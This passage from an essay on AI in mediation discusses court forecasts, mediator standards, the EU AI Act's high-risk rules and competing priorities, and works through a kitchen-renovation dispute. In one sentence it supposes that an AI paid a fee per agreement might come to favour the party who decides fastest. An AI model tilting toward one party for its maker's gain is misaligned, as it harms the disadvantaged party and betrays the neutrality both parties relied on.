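Couples would not have to accept the AI's figure, but they would have to hear it, which is a serious departure from evaluation on request. If everyone receives a forecast, nobody looks weak by declining one. It would also help a spouse who knows no law and would not think to ask. But some couples might have agreed on terms that suit their family better than a court's likely order, and a figure from a court's own system would carry a lot of authority. The AI could wait until both had described what they wanted and tried to find their own terms.

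If the talks failed, the couple would go to a judge who already had "the full record of what was agreed and what remains." If that record contains only the agreed terms and a list of open issues, it would save time. But if it includes their conversations and rejected offers, the spouses would have the same reason to hide things as people whose mediator may become their arbitrator. The courts should also keep the AI's forecast out of the file, so that a spouse who rejected it gets a decision from a judge who hasn't read it.

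### Professional standards and European law

The main American rules for mediators are the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three professional organisations, including the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association, revised in 2005. They warn that mixing mediation with another professional role is problematic and tell mediators to keep the roles distinct. A mediator may give information they are qualified to give, if this is consistent with the other standards, and may suggest arbitration or neutral evaluation. A mediator who wants to take on another role in the same dispute, such as arbitrator, must first explain what the change would mean and get the parties' consent.

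These standards would allow an AI to do med-arb if both people agreed to it, but not to start acting as a judge halfway through a mediation. They were written for human mediators, though, and have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. Garcia Ayala and colleagues report that there are draft guidelines on generative AI in mediation, but that nobody enforces them yet. *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist*, from AFCC Ontario, an association of family-justice professionals, recommends AI for tasks such as intake, scheduling, summarising notes and preparing first drafts of agreements, none of which requires asking the AI who is right.

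The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, which are stricter for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps a judge research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. As Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) explains, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data behind it, keep technical records and provide for human oversight.

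These duties probably wouldn't apply to most AI mediators. For dispute resolution, *Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory text, limits the category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) therefore exclude AI for procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. An AI that drafts a binding award would normally be included.

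The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Parties can ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable, and under the draft guidelines, whether a procedure has legal effects depends on national law and is decided case by case. In consumer disputes, an outcome has legal effects even if it binds only the business. If the homeowner used a complaints scheme whose decisions bound only the contractor, an AI that applied the law for that scheme would probably be high-risk. Separate 2025 amendments to the EU's consumer rules require such schemes to tell the parties about automated decision-making and let them ask for a human to review the outcome.

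Aceris Law reports that sixteen arbitration organisations, including the American Arbitration Association, wrote to the Commission in July 2026 to object to other parts of the draft. They argued that the duties should not fall on organisations that only administer cases, since the arbitrators make the decisions. Aceris Law also considers it unclear whether the association's AI arbitrator would come under the Act.

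These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act will regulate AI according to whether the outcome is binding, which is a poor guide to how much influence the AI has. An AI whose mistaken forecast persuades the homeowner to sign for $9,000 could fall outside the high-risk category. An AI that made the same mistake in a draft award would fall inside it, even though a human arbitrator could correct the award.

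### Whose values come first

Even with rules on consent, it remains unclear whom an AI should obey when the people around it want different things. An AI that assists a mediation might follow the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution that hosts the mediation or whoever pays for it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this problem the "prioritization challenge" and argue that any choice will conflict with what at least one of them wants.

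The mediators they interviewed, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, disagreed about evaluation too. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought an AI could be a "second voice" that gives clients the odds she feels unable to give herself. Lina said it would be easier for AI to replace judges than mediators, because a mediator has to build trust and handle emotions. But if Sophie's AI gave the odds while she stayed silent, her clients would still receive an evaluation during her mediation, and some would assume she agreed with it.

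Another mediator, Caleb, described a school dispute between Central American and Armenian students. Caleb's junior colleague Jose shared a background with the Central American students and spoke some Spanish slang with them. Jose then began telling students that things they had said or done were wrong. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagine an AI that privately alerts mediators when they depart from an agreed plan. It might have warned Jose in time, but it might also have flagged the slang that helped him build trust. Caleb valued strict impartiality and Jose valued rapport, so an AI would have to prioritize one of these values. Nobody has built or tested this system, so the example shows a design difficulty but not how often it would occur.

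A workable order for evaluation is to put the law and the parties' safety first, then whatever both parties have agreed, and to give no opinion on the merits where they disagree. The mediator's own style would matter only within those limits, and the payer's interest in a quick settlement should not count. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an AI whose maker earns a fee for each agreement may come to favour whichever party can decide fastest. In the kitchen dispute, that might be the contractor with a lawyer on the phone.

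Conflicts can remain even with this order. A host institution may want every couple to hear a forecast, as in the Canadian proposal, when one spouse doesn't want to hear it. An institution that overrides a party's wishes in this way should at least tell both parties before they begin and explain why.

### An evaluation in the kitchen dispute

The contractor and the homeowner have both described what happened and uploaded the contract, the photographs and the delivery note. The AI has asked each of them for solutions, but they are still far apart. The contractor says the repairs would cost $1,000, while the homeowner has a quote for $5,000.

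The AI sends each of them the same private message: "I can tell you both what I think a court would do about the bill. You would get the same opinion at the same time. At least one of you will probably dislike it, and I could be wrong. I'll go ahead only if you both want me to. I won't tell either of you the other's answer, though you may be able to guess. You could ask a lawyer instead. Would you like to hear my opinion?"

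Both say yes. Before writing anything in the shared thread, the AI puts its forecast through the role-swap test. The figures barely change, so it writes:

"I think a court would start with the $10,000 price and subtract the reasonable cost of fixing the defects. The photographs show two doors out of line, so I expect some deduction, but I can't tell how much. If the repairs cost $1,000, the award would be about $9,000, and if they cost $5,000, it would be about $5,000. The contract calls 1 May an estimate, so I doubt the delay would reduce the bill much, but I'm less sure of that. I haven't seen evidence of whether the supplier caused the delay, so I have no view on whether anyone lied. I may also have missed a local rule that a lawyer would know."

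The AI leaves out the $7,000 midpoint, partly because a single figure would probably dominate the rest of the conversation. It then adds, "This doesn't bind either of you. You can settle on different terms, get another opinion or leave it to a court. Have I got anything wrong? If not, what would you like to do?"

The contractor objects that one of the doors was straight when the crew left, and that the homeowner's brother has since taken it off to move a fridge. The homeowner agrees that the brother removed it but says it was already crooked. The AI replies that if the contractor is right, the deduction should cover only the other door, but that it can't tell who is right from the photographs because they have no dates.

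The homeowner suggests paying an independent builder to look at both doors. The contractor will share the fee if neither of them knows the builder. Whatever the builder finds, the homeowner also wants to hear what happened with the cabinets. The contractor offers to look for the supplier's emails that evening. The AI writes down their agreement and asks each of them to check it.
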